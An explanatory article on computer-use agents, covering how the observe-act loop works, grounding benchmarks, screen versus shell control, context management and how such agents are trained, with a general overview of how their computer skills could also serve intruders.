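# Computer-use agents that operate desktops and shells: what they can do and how they could be misused

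## What is a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer through its screen, its shell or both, choosing each action based on what it has just observed. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as filing last month's receipts, and the agent opens programs, finds files, and clicks or types until it judges the job finished. As of late 2026, several companies include such agents in their standard AI subscriptions. Security researchers also study them because the ability to operate a computer can also help in breaking into one.

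Definitions of "computer-use agent" vary in breadth. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) limits the term to systems that read the screen through screenshots or the accessibility tree, a text description of on-screen elements used by screen readers for blind people, and act with mouse and keyboard. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) also includes terminal agents, which turn a request into typed commands and run them, and agents that use both screen and terminal. The broader definition suits a discussion of misuse because intruders do much of their work with typed commands.

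### The parts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Recent models also accept images, so they can work from a picture of a screen. By itself, a model only produces output. For example, it can write a birthday invitation but cannot send it.

To do something like send an email, a model makes a tool call, which is a short piece of structured output that names an operation and its details, such as a weather lookup for Leeds on Saturday. Ordinary software recognises the call, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. In an agent, this software is called the harness. It captures observations, carries out actions, keeps the history and enforces limits. Most users encounter it as the confirmation box that appears before an email is sent.

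An agent, then, is a model and a harness that together carry out a task. At a product launch in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents more loosely as systems that "can do work for you independently". The programmer Simon Willison recorded the remark in *Introducing Operator* and called the term notoriously vague. The practical test is whether the system books a table for the user or only explains how to book one.

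Agents operate a computer mainly through a graphical interface or a shell. A graphical interface consists of windows, buttons and menus that a person uses with a mouse and keyboard. A shell is a program that runs typed commands and returns text; one typed line can rename a thousand photographs. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of how interfaces affect agents, explains why neither is enough. Graphical interfaces are designed for users who can find controls by eye and interpret continuous visual feedback, which is laborious for a language model. Typed commands are concise and structured, but most desktop applications offer no general set of them. Where commands exist, they often cover only a narrow range of functions, such as importing and exporting files.

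Many programs also have an application programming interface, or API, through which other software can send them precise requests. A calendar's API lets a travel website add a flight without anyone opening the calendar. If a program has no API, the screen may be the only way for an agent to use it. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for web, desktop and mobile, gives this as the reason for research on screen control.

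An agent may work in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running as a program inside a real one, as when a Mac owner runs Windows in a window. Researchers use virtual machines to test agents. In OSWorld, a widely used test that the research group Epoch AI has reviewed, the model receives written instructions and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A sandbox is an isolated machine or container meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything else. A virtual machine with no network connection and no personal files is a sandbox, but giving it internet access and the user's passwords makes it a poor one.

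### Chatbot, script and agent

Suppose an office manager needs to download the electricity bill from the supplier's website each month and save it in a shared folder. A chatbot can explain how to do this, but the manager still has to do every step. If the website looks different from the explanation, the manager has to describe the difference to the chatbot.

A script is a fixed list of instructions written in advance. To download a supplier's monthly bill, it logs in, goes to a known address and saves the file, quickly, cheaply and in the same way every month. If the supplier moves the download button or puts a customer survey in front of it, the script stops or saves the survey under the bill's filename.

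An agent receives the goal instead of the steps. It can close the survey, look for the button in its new place and check that the saved bill is for the right month. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes an early model that took account of past screenshots and actions and could correct itself when something unexpected happened. An agent is slower and less predictable than a program that follows fixed steps. In a few trials that OpenAI published with the model, it found a suitable concert hall in London in eight of ten attempts when the request specified the hours and mentioned the website's filters, but in only three of ten without those hints.

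The contrast also matters for crime, because an agent could in principle let someone attack a system without technical skill or a prewritten script. Someone who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs the skill to follow them, and a script works only against the systems its author had in mind.

### From web-page experiments to a product feature

Long before language models, researchers in human–computer interaction built "interface agents" that operated a program on a user's command. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) treats these as the forerunners of today's computer-use agents. According to *Surfer 2*, developers first used scripts and hand-written rules for particular repetitive tasks, then reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) together with computer vision, and then language models, which can handle a far wider range of instructions.

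Much of the early work with language models took place on web pages. WebArena, one of the best-known tests, has agents complete tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and similar sites. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it an early step from grading what a model writes towards grading what its actions accomplish. Other researchers built environments that simulate a whole computer, which the *Computer Use Survey* lists separately from the web-only ones.

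Anthropic released the first computer-use product from a leading AI company on 22 October 2024, as a public beta for developers. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a model that looks at a screen, moves a cursor, clicks and types. Anthropic called the feature cumbersome and error-prone, and the model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, but firms such as Canva and DoorDash were already trying it on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. On the day of release, Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to provide their own machine and send the model text and screenshots of its current state. Anthropic's demonstration ran in a Linux virtual machine with a few applications.

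OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, at first only for US subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. It worked in a remote browser rather than on the customer's machine. Operator handed control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). The Chinese startup Manus released a rival in March, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and in July OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT.

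Meanwhile, companies built a second line of products around the shell. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both from 2025, are coding agents that read a software project, edit its files, run commands and use the results to decide what to change next. By April 2026, more than three million developers were using Codex every week, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). A shell can be used for much more than coding, and people soon gave these agents other work.

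The two lines of development came together in the spring of 2026. On 23 March, Anthropic let Claude Code and its office counterpart, Cowork, operate the customer's own desktop. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), the agent first tries a direct connection to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar, and uses the mouse and keyboard only where no connection exists, because working through the screen is slower. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) described desktop control as a fallback and noted that Windows users got it on 3 April. On 16 April, Codex gained the ability to use any application on a Mac. It has its own cursor, so several agents can work in the background while the owner does something else. It can also schedule work for itself and resume a task over days or weeks.

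In September, the education consultant Leon Furze (2026) judged in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that the newest models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had mostly solved computer use. He based this on his own everyday work with agents, which included website maintenance and business administration. Two months earlier, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) had reported a test of longer tasks in which the best agent fully completed only about a fifth, though the models Furze praised were released later.

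Customers have since come to expect desktop control. On 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents that each have a computer in the cloud, to compete with Meta's Muse, according to a news item that runs alongside MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026). Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on 19 November. In *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, Friedman (2026) pitched it as a way to automate repetitive tasks. Google's examples include preparing photographs of old clothes for resale websites. *Google's Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users' Behalf* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, presented the release as Google catching up with other popular assistants.

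Over these two years, agents became more skilled and also began to run on people's own desktops. The 2024 demonstration could damage little beyond a disposable virtual machine. An agent on someone's desktop works among that person's files, and often in a browser already logged in to their email and their employer's systems.

### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. Software makers issue updates to fix the vulnerabilities they know about, but a machine stays exposed until its owner installs the update, and some owners take months.

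A credential is anything that proves a user's identity to a computer, such as a password, a key file, or the token that keeps a browser logged in. Someone with a stolen credential may not need an exploit, because the system treats them as the rightful user. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system by any means, together with whatever the intruder does inside. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, so a victim with good backups still has a reason to pay.

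Intrusions carried out for money tend to follow the same phases. In an attack on a regional accountancy firm, for example, the attackers first choose the firm, perhaps because it holds valuable data, or perhaps only because an internet search turned up an out-of-date machine there. They get in with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an exploit. The first machine they reach, which may be a receptionist's, is seldom the one they want, so they spread, looking for more credentials and for routes to the servers that hold client records and backups. Then they steal the data, damage it or both. Finally, they try to profit by negotiating a ransom, selling the records or defrauding the firm's clients.

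Real attacks don't always follow these phases in order. Attackers go back a phase when they hit an obstacle, and spies may stop after copying data and hope nobody notices. The phases also require different skills, so criminals often specialise, and some gangs buy access to a network from people who only break in and sell access. A report that an AI "carried out an attack" can therefore mean very different things. For example, the agent may only have picked out exposed machines, and a person may have done everything that followed.

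### Why the same ability serves an office worker and an intruder

In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic said it chose to teach its model general computer skills, rather than build a separate tool for each task, so that the model could use the software people already use. OpenAI made a similar case for its own model, which was meant to work with any software made for humans. This generality provides most of the commercial value, but it also leaves no natural line between permitted and forbidden uses.

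An office worker might need to find every file that mentions payroll on forty machines and copy them to one place for an audit. A system administrator, the person who keeps an organisation's computers running, might do the same before moving the company to new servers, and an intruder might do it to steal the files. All three log in, search, read and copy, and their commands can be identical. The differences are whether the owner of the machines gave permission and what happens to the copies afterwards, which may not appear on the screen.

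System administration overlaps most closely with intrusion. Administrators routinely open shells on remote machines, list user accounts, change permissions and install software on many computers at once, and an intruder spreading through a network does much the same. The April 2026 update that let Codex operate a Mac also let it connect to remote machines, because developers keep some of their work there.

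Anthropic warned in its first announcement that computer use might provide a new route for spam, misinformation and fraud. OpenAI also acknowledged misuse from the start, listing it first among the three classes of risk it prepared for. Some malicious requests are easy to recognise, since hardly anyone has an honest need for a working ransom demand. Other misuses require specialised knowledge, and an agent that handles spreadsheets well may be useless at finding an unknown vulnerability. Coding agents are more likely to have that skill, because finding flaws in software is part of a programmer's normal work. A developer might ask an agent to list vulnerabilities so that they can be repaired before anyone else finds them, but an attacker could use the same list to plan an attack.

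## How does the loop between model and computer work?

A computer-use agent repeats a short cycle called the observe-act loop. The harness captures the state of the machine, the model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and captures the result. The loop is the same whether the agent clicks through an online shop or types commands on a developer's laptop, but the model's inputs and available actions differ.

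### One cycle

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename a photograph on the desktop. The harness takes a screenshot and adds it to the history, a growing record that began with the user's request. It then sends the whole history to the model, because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls. The model replies with a tool call, for example a right-click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 300 from the top. The harness reads the position from the reply, moves the pointer there and clicks. It waits a moment for the menu to open, takes another screenshot and goes round again, this time to choose "Rename". In outline:

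```
history = [user's request]
repeat, up to the step limit:
    observation = capture(machine)
    add observation to history
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply is DONE: stop (the model judges the task finished)
    if reply is FAIL: stop (the model judges the task impossible)
    carry out the action in reply
    wait for the machine to settle
stop (no steps left)
```

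*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets agents reply DONE, FAIL, or WAIT when they should do nothing. A correct FAIL earns credit because people sometimes ask for things their software cannot do. DONE means only that the model judges the task finished, and an agent can reply DONE while the file is still unsaved.

In Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action. The sample code also stops after ten rounds so that a stuck agent cannot run up a large bill. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a much harder successor to that test and allowed up to 500 steps in its experiments.

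If the harness takes its screenshot before a menu has opened, the click appears to have failed and the model may click again, so the harness needs to pause first. Huawei's openJiuwen team set this pause at 0.8 seconds for the agent it presents in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026). Anthropic's tool also lets the model request a pause of up to 300 seconds while a program loads. Anthropic warns developers that its model sometimes makes the opposite mistake and continues as if an action had worked, without checking.

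### The loop as a decision process

Xie and colleagues describe the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. It has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the computer. The state at step *t*, written *s*ₜ, includes every file, setting and open window, whether or not it appears on the screen.
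- *O* is the set of possible observations. The observation *o*ₜ is what the agent receives at step *t*, such as the user's instruction and a screenshot.
- *A* is the set of available actions, and *a*ₜ is the action the agent takes at step *t*.
- *T* is the transition function, *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*. It gives the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). If *a*ₜ is pressing Delete with a photograph selected, *s*ₜ₊₁ is a computer with that photograph in the bin.
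- *R* is the reward function, *R*: *S* × *A* → [0, 1]. At the end of the run it gives 1 for a finished task, a fraction for a partly finished one and 0 otherwise.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model is the policy, written π. The openJiuwen team writes the model's choice of action as *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is the context that the harness assembles for that call from the request, the history and its own records. The "~" means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same screen may lead to different clicks.

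The process is only partially observable because *o*ₜ leaves out most of *s*ₜ. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) treats the screen as a function *f* that draws the state as a picture, *o*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ). Different states can produce the same picture. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may hold a formula or a typed number, and there may be hidden rows above it. Better vision cannot help a model recover information that the picture does not contain, so the agent has to act to find out, for instance by clicking on the cell to see whether it holds a formula.

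The formula for *T* is also a simplification, because real computers change while the agent is thinking. For example, a colleague may send a correction after the agent has read the original message. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks include such corrections, and an agent that never checks the inbox again gets the task wrong.

### What the model receives and what it can do

A screenshot is the most general kind of observation, because any program that a person can operate must draw something on the screen. Qwen-CUA, an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLANG Lab, receives only screenshots. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) explains that this lets the same interface work unchanged across browsers and desktop applications. Screenshots are large inputs, though. Each one takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (short pieces of text or image), according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser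 use with Claude* (2026).

The accessibility tree lists the same elements in text form, so the model does not have to recognise a button in a picture, but the tree for a crowded window can be very long. Xie and colleagues found that the tree helped some models and misled others. Web pages have a similar structure, the document object model (DOM).

Terminal text is what a shell prints after a command. It is compact and exact, so the model receives the precise characters of a filename, which might be blurred in a screenshot. However, it covers only what the agent requested, and many commands print nothing when they succeed. An observation in any form may include text that a stranger wrote to mislead the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

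Actions vary just as much. Anthropic's tool offers 17, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations, and zooming in on part of the screen. A click needs correct x and y coordinates. Keystrokes need no coordinates but go to whichever window is active, so an agent may type a customer's address into a calendar reminder that pops up at the wrong moment. The openJiuwen harness therefore sends input to a named window only if it can bring that window to the front, and otherwise reports a failure. A shell command can do far more in one step than a click, so a mistake in it can do more damage.

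A model can also return several actions in one reply, such as clicking on a search box, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot. The harness carries them out in order. If one fails, it skips the rest and reports the skipped actions to the model. Batching saves time because the model does not have to inspect the screen after every keystroke. Anthropic recommends batching for predictable work, such as filling in several fields of a form, and advises against it when the agent is exploring an unfamiliar program. A click on the wrong button still counts as successful, so the harness carries out the remaining actions as if the click had been correct. An application that requires a person to approve important actions has to get approval before each one, since a single reply might both fill in an order and submit it.

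### Finding the right place to click

Grounding means finding the exact location of a described element on the screen. A model may correctly decide to press Save but click Print, the button next to it.

The usual test is *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications including Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. People with at least five years' experience of the software supplied them. The model has to give the position of the one element that matches the instruction, and its answer counts as correct if the point falls inside a box that the annotators drew. On average the target covers 0.07% of the screen, which on a common 1920 × 1080 display would be a square about 38 pixels wide. The best model in the original study scored 18.9%. The score rose to 48.1% when the system used a second model's suggestions to search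 smaller and smaller areas.

Current models do far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools, against 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.3%. In a table of published results in *MHVF* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 scores 87.9% with successive cropping, and two systems built on models with only eight billion parameters score about 80%. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports 66.6% for a model half that size.

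Icons without labels remain harder to locate than text. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL found only 14.1% of icons in engineering software. Making it inspect promising parts of the screen more closely raised this to 40.6% and its overall score to 68.7%.

Even an agent with a good score may miss clicks during a long task. If it hit each target with a probability of 92.7%, and every click were independent, it would make ten clicks without a miss only 47% of the time. Agents usually do better in practice, because ordinary buttons are larger than ScreenSpot-Pro's targets and an agent can notice a miss and try again.

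The harness causes some missed clicks. Developers often shrink screenshots before sending them to the model, so the harness must convert the model's answer back to the real screen. It multiplies the *x* coordinate by the screen's width and divides by the picture's width. If the screen is 2,560 pixels wide and the picture 1,280, a click at 400 belongs at 800. A harness that skips this conversion puts clicks in the wrong place. Shrinking also removes detail. In an example from Anthropic, a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution display becomes about five pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 picture. Zooming in helps with such small targets, and keyboard shortcuts avoid the need to click them.

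### One task, done twice

Take a folder called Invoices, which holds three PDF invoices and a blank spreadsheet called Totals. The user wants the sum of the invoices in the spreadsheet. An agent working by screen, with one action per reply, could proceed like this:

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desktop with the Invoices folder | Double-click the folder |
| 2 | Three invoices and Totals | Double-click the first invoice |
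| 3 | Invoice for £120.00 | Close it with a keyboard shortcut |
| 4 | Invoices folder | Double-click the second invoice |
| 5 | Invoice for £85.50 | Close it |
| 6 | Invoices folder | Double-click the third invoice |
| 7 | Invoice for £240.00 | Close it |
| 8 | Invoices folder | Double-click Totals |
| 9 | Blank sheet, first cell selected | Type the three amounts, each on its own line |
| 10 | Three amounts, fourth cell selected | Type a formula that adds them up |
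| 11 | Fourth cell displays 445.50 | Press the keys for Save |
| 12 | Saved spreadsheet | Reply DONE |

That makes eleven actions and twelve calls to the model. An agent with a shell could do the same job in four commands and five calls:

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty command line | List the files in Invoices |
| 2 | Names of three PDFs and Totals | Extract the text of every invoice and print the lines containing "Total" |
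| 3 | Three lines, ending in 120.00, 85.50 and 240.00 | Run a short script that writes the amounts and a sum formula into Totals |
| 4 | New command line, no error message | Read the saved file back and add up its amounts |
| 5 | Three amounts, the formula and 445.50 | Reply DONE |

The gap widens as the folder grows. The screen agent needs two more actions for each extra invoice, so *n* invoices take 2*n* + 5 actions, and forty take 85. The shell agent still needs four commands, as long as the invoices share a layout.

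A scanned invoice is a photograph with no text to extract, so the shell agent would need to run a text-recognition program or view the page itself. The screen agent could read it like any other invoice. If an invoice gives one total before tax and another after it, both agents have to determine which one the user wants. If the user already has Totals open when the shell agent updates it, the window may keep showing the old version. The openJiuwen agent handles such cases by using code when the result belongs in a file and the graphical interface when an open application must hold the result.

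### When the history no longer fits

A model's context window limits how much material it can accept in one call. Anthropic estimates that screenshots, together with instructions and other text, can fill a window of 200,000 tokens in well under 100 actions. By that measure, the screenshots alone for forty invoices would take up between 86,000 and 155,000 tokens. Longer jobs go well beyond the window. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with about 30 in the original test.

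Some newer models accept up to a million tokens, but each screenshot kept in the history makes every later step more expensive, because the harness resends the history every round. Old screenshots can also mislead the model, because they show windows that have since changed or closed.

The simplest remedy is to replace old screenshots with a short note that an image was there. Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20 screenshots and removes the oldest ten together when it passes that number. It does this because AI companies charge less for the opening part of a history if it has not changed since the previous call, and deleting one screenshot per round would keep losing this discount. The model's reasoning and actions stay in the history as text. By the time the agent opens the spreadsheet, the screenshot of the first invoice may be gone, and the amount remains in the history only if the model wrote it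 down.

It is less clear how many screenshots an agent should keep. The openJiuwen agent normally keeps three. On 93 tasks that involved several applications, it scored 89.5%, compared with 82.9% when it kept only one and 84.0% when it kept them all. But the team also switched off other aids in the two lower-scoring versions, including reminders about unsaved work, and ran each version once. The results are therefore better evidence for the combination of features than for keeping three screenshots.

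For text, the usual remedy is summarising, also called compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the agent pauses, a language model summarises the history so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Agents often do this well before the context window is full, because their performance can decline as the history grows. A summary can omit something important, such as the user's request to leave out invoices already paid. Anthropic therefore advises developers to preserve the user's instructions word for word and to record failed attempts so that the agent does not repeat them. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) does not summarise the original request, the latest screen or the last few steps. It discards old screen positions because buttons may have moved.

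Written notes make an agent less reliant on a single summary. NorthCUA's agent can save a fact when it finds it, such as a figure and the file it came from. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can similarly keep notes from one context window to the next. Codex also keeps the earlier windows searchable, so the model can look up a requirement or test result missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature because repeated summaries can lose details, such as why an earlier repair failed. However, the model must realise that something is missing before it can search for it.

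Some facts never appear in the history. The openJiuwen harness counts the edits in each window since the last save and, after six, reminds the model to save. It also counts identical failures, suggesting a different approach after three and blocking the action after six. Ordinary software does this counting more reliably than a language model working from old screenshots.

### Screen or shell?

The invoice example favours the shell, but many tasks have no convenient file to edit. In May 2026, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* tested how far coding agents could get on tasks meant for screen control. It installed Codex and Claude Code inside the machines of OSWorld-Verified, the version of *OSWorld* that its maintainers repaired in July 2025. It gave each agent the task as written and no special method for controlling the screen.

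| Model | By screen | Through a coding agent | Coding agent, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The coding agents originally scored 25 to 28 points below the screen-based agents. An audit of the coding agents' results closed most of that gap, but the screen results had no matching audit, so the original scores are the fairer comparison. Even by those scores, the coding agents completed about half the tasks through the command line. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is good at using a screen, unless the testers restricted its shell access.

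A month later, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a more tightly controlled comparison. Screen agents and command-line agents attempted the same 440 tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and final checks. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%, but took about three minutes per task, compared with nearly eight for the screen agent.

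Unlike a normal coding agent, these command-line agents could not write their own scripts to change files. They could use only a fixed library of commands for each application. The researchers examined 80 failures and traced 94% to gaps or faults in that library. After they repaired the commands, the score rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper limit because they used the test's own checks to decide what to repair. The screen agents failed for other reasons, such as missing a menu, doing steps in the wrong order or stopping too early.

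In July, Yang and colleagues tested StateAct, a harness that combines the two. Its main agent uses a shell, Python and a file editor to read and change files, application data and web-page structure directly. It cannot operate the screen, so if it finds no other route, it passes that part of the job to a helper agent with a mouse and keyboard. Another helper handles websites. The main agent needed the screen helper in 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and on only 1.1% of its own steps.

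With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the share of tasks completed in full rose from 20.6% in a standard screen-based harness to 26.9%. The average share of checkpoints passed per task rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the shares completed in full were almost level, at 77.3% and 78.4%, so the benefit seems to come mainly on long tasks.

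Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| No final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| No summarising or written plan | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Shell only, without helpers or final check | 15.7% | 45.9% |

An agent with only a shell did worse than the ordinary screen agent. The screen helper handled only a small share of the steps, but replacing it with a weaker model lowered the partial score to 43.2%, because a task can depend on one visual step that no command can perform.

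The final check reads files directly but still misses many errors. When the main agent signals that it has finished, a separate agent inspects the saved result without reading the main agent's account of its work. In one case, this checker found that only eight of 14 events had been saved to the calendar. But it wrongly passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it checked. Most of those contained a wrong value or a misunderstanding, and the checker tended to misread the same sources in the same way as the main agent.

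By November, the openJiuwen team had built an agent that chooses between a click and a shell command at every step. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for the same model in Anthropic's agent. Both agents had a limit of 100 steps, but the openJiuwen agent's shell commands did not count towards it. Its harness also checked each task before starting and confirmed that input reached the right window, so shell access explains only part of the ten-point difference.

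## How are models trained to operate a computer?

Developers usually train a computer-use agent in four stages. They start with a general model that has learned from text and images, and teach it to find things on a screen. Next they have it imitate recorded sessions of people at work. Finally it practises on simulated computers, receiving a reward for each task it finishes. Many developers mix these stages or repeat the later ones several times.

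### Pretraining and grounding

In pretraining, a model is given an enormous collection of text and images and repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model can explain what a spreadsheet is for but may be very bad at using one. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published agent that began as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from Alibaba. Before further training, that model completed 5.0% of the tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark.

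Some developers add a second round of pretraining on computer use. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that drew on tutorials, instructional videos and recorded demonstrations. Most such material shows what to click but not why, so ByteDance installed recording software on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The annotators included experts as well as novices using unfamiliar programs, whose web searches and false starts also became training data.

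For grounding, each training example pairs a screenshot with a description of one element and its position. Accessibility trees can supply these labels automatically. Wang and colleagues extracted 189,000 labelled boxes from such trees and added them to existing collections.

A good agent needs more than grounding. The general model Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% on OSWorld-G, a grounding test, slightly above the 45.7% scored by a much smaller OpenCUA model. But it completed only about 4% of whole tasks, compared with 23% for the OpenCUA model.

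### Imitating people

The small model's advantage came largely from imitation. Wang and colleagues recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard while people carried out 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, in more than 140 applications. One task could produce thousands of tiny signals, which software condensed into an average of 18.6 actions, each paired with a screenshot. The software took the screenshot from the last distinct frame before the pointer started moving. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on a screenshot from that moment could learn simply to click wherever the pointer is.

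In the notation of the previous section, imitation raises π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), the probability that the model gives to the action the person took. A model trained this way on screenshots and actions alone completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning behind each step and flag the annotators' mistakes. Training skipped the faulty actions but kept the later reasoning that identified and corrected them. The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0%, 40 percentage points more than the model it started from. Besides the human demonstrations, its training data included 8,000 sessions by an agent built on OpenAI's o3.

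Models trained to imitate recordings of people using a computer learn little about recovering from their own mistakes. People who know a program seldom make the mistakes a model makes, so even a larger set of recordings would rarely show how to recover from them. ByteDance addressed this by having the model propose each action during a live session, while an annotator accepted the proposal or replaced it with a better one.

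### Practice with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more probable. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, describe an agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that learned mostly from its own attempts. The reward depends on a script *V*, written for that one task, which inspects the machine when the agent stops:

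*R* = 1 if *V*(*s*ₙ) is true, and 0 otherwise

Here *s*ₙ is the state of the computer after the last step. For the invoice task in the previous section, the script might open Totals and check that it contains the three amounts and a cell that equals 445.50. The agent gets no credit if only two of the amounts are correct, and the script does not check whether it used the mouse or the keyboard.

Xue and colleagues needed tens of thousands of tasks, so they had a model write each task and its script together. Software ran every script in a sandbox and returned any errors to the model for repair. A reference agent then attempted the task, and people inspected cases in which the script and a separate scoring model gave very different pass rates. Such checks are necessary because models often write bad scripts, and an agent can learn nothing from a task it can never pass. In one set of experiments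 in *VerifierBench* (2026), between 68 and 75 of 222 model-written scripts rejected every attempt, including the correct ones.

One common method, GRPO, runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Each attempt *i* receives an "advantage":

*Â*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed attempt about −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, their rewards are the same and the agent learns nothing from them. Developers therefore use most of their computing time on tasks that the agent sometimes completes.

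All these attempts need computers to run on. ByteDance used several thousand virtual machines, and Meituan's system can run more than 100,000 sandboxes at once. Xu Youyang (2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating its model Kimi K3. A sandbox could be idle for up to 98% of its lifetime while the model chose its actions, so Moonshot built software that pauses idle sandboxes and frees their hardware until the model acts.

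Xue and colleagues tried group comparison only in preliminary experiments. Their published agent learned from stored attempts. It imitated its own successes, after another model had removed the redundant steps. For failures, the team found the first step at which a failed attempt departed from a successful one, and trained the model to prefer the better action there. They also trained it to stop and reassess after a mistake instead of carrying on. The starting model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 41.0% on OSWorld-Verified, and EvoCUA-32B scored 56.7%. The gain breaks down as follows:

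| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More complete set of actions | 4.84 |
| Imitating about 1,000 model-generated sessions | 2.62 |
| Imitating its own successes | 3.13 |
| Learning from its failures | 3.21 |
| Repeating the last two stages | 1.90 |

The largest single gain came from giving the model actions it had lacked, such as holding down Shift while clicking, without which some spreadsheet work is practically impossible. The training also lowered the model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test, from 57.1% to 49.8%, which Xue and colleagues attribute mainly to a mismatch in the general data they mixed in.

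### When no script can check the result

Many tasks have no result that a script can check. If a user asks for a good hotel near a conference, no file on the machine holds the right answer. For these tasks, developers use a verifier, usually a language model that reads the record of an attempt and judges whether it succeeded. For open-ended web tasks, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 itself as the verifier and gave it the text history and the last five screenshots. A verifier that sees so few screenshots can miss an early mistake, such as adding an unwanted warranty to the shopping basket.

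*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, April 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, which judges agents' attempts at web tasks. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it cannot tailor them to what the agent did. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, scores the criteria against them, and checks separately for side effects that nobody requested. It gives a process score, which is the share of available points the agent earned for its work, and an outcome verdict, which is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page because it has no password can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

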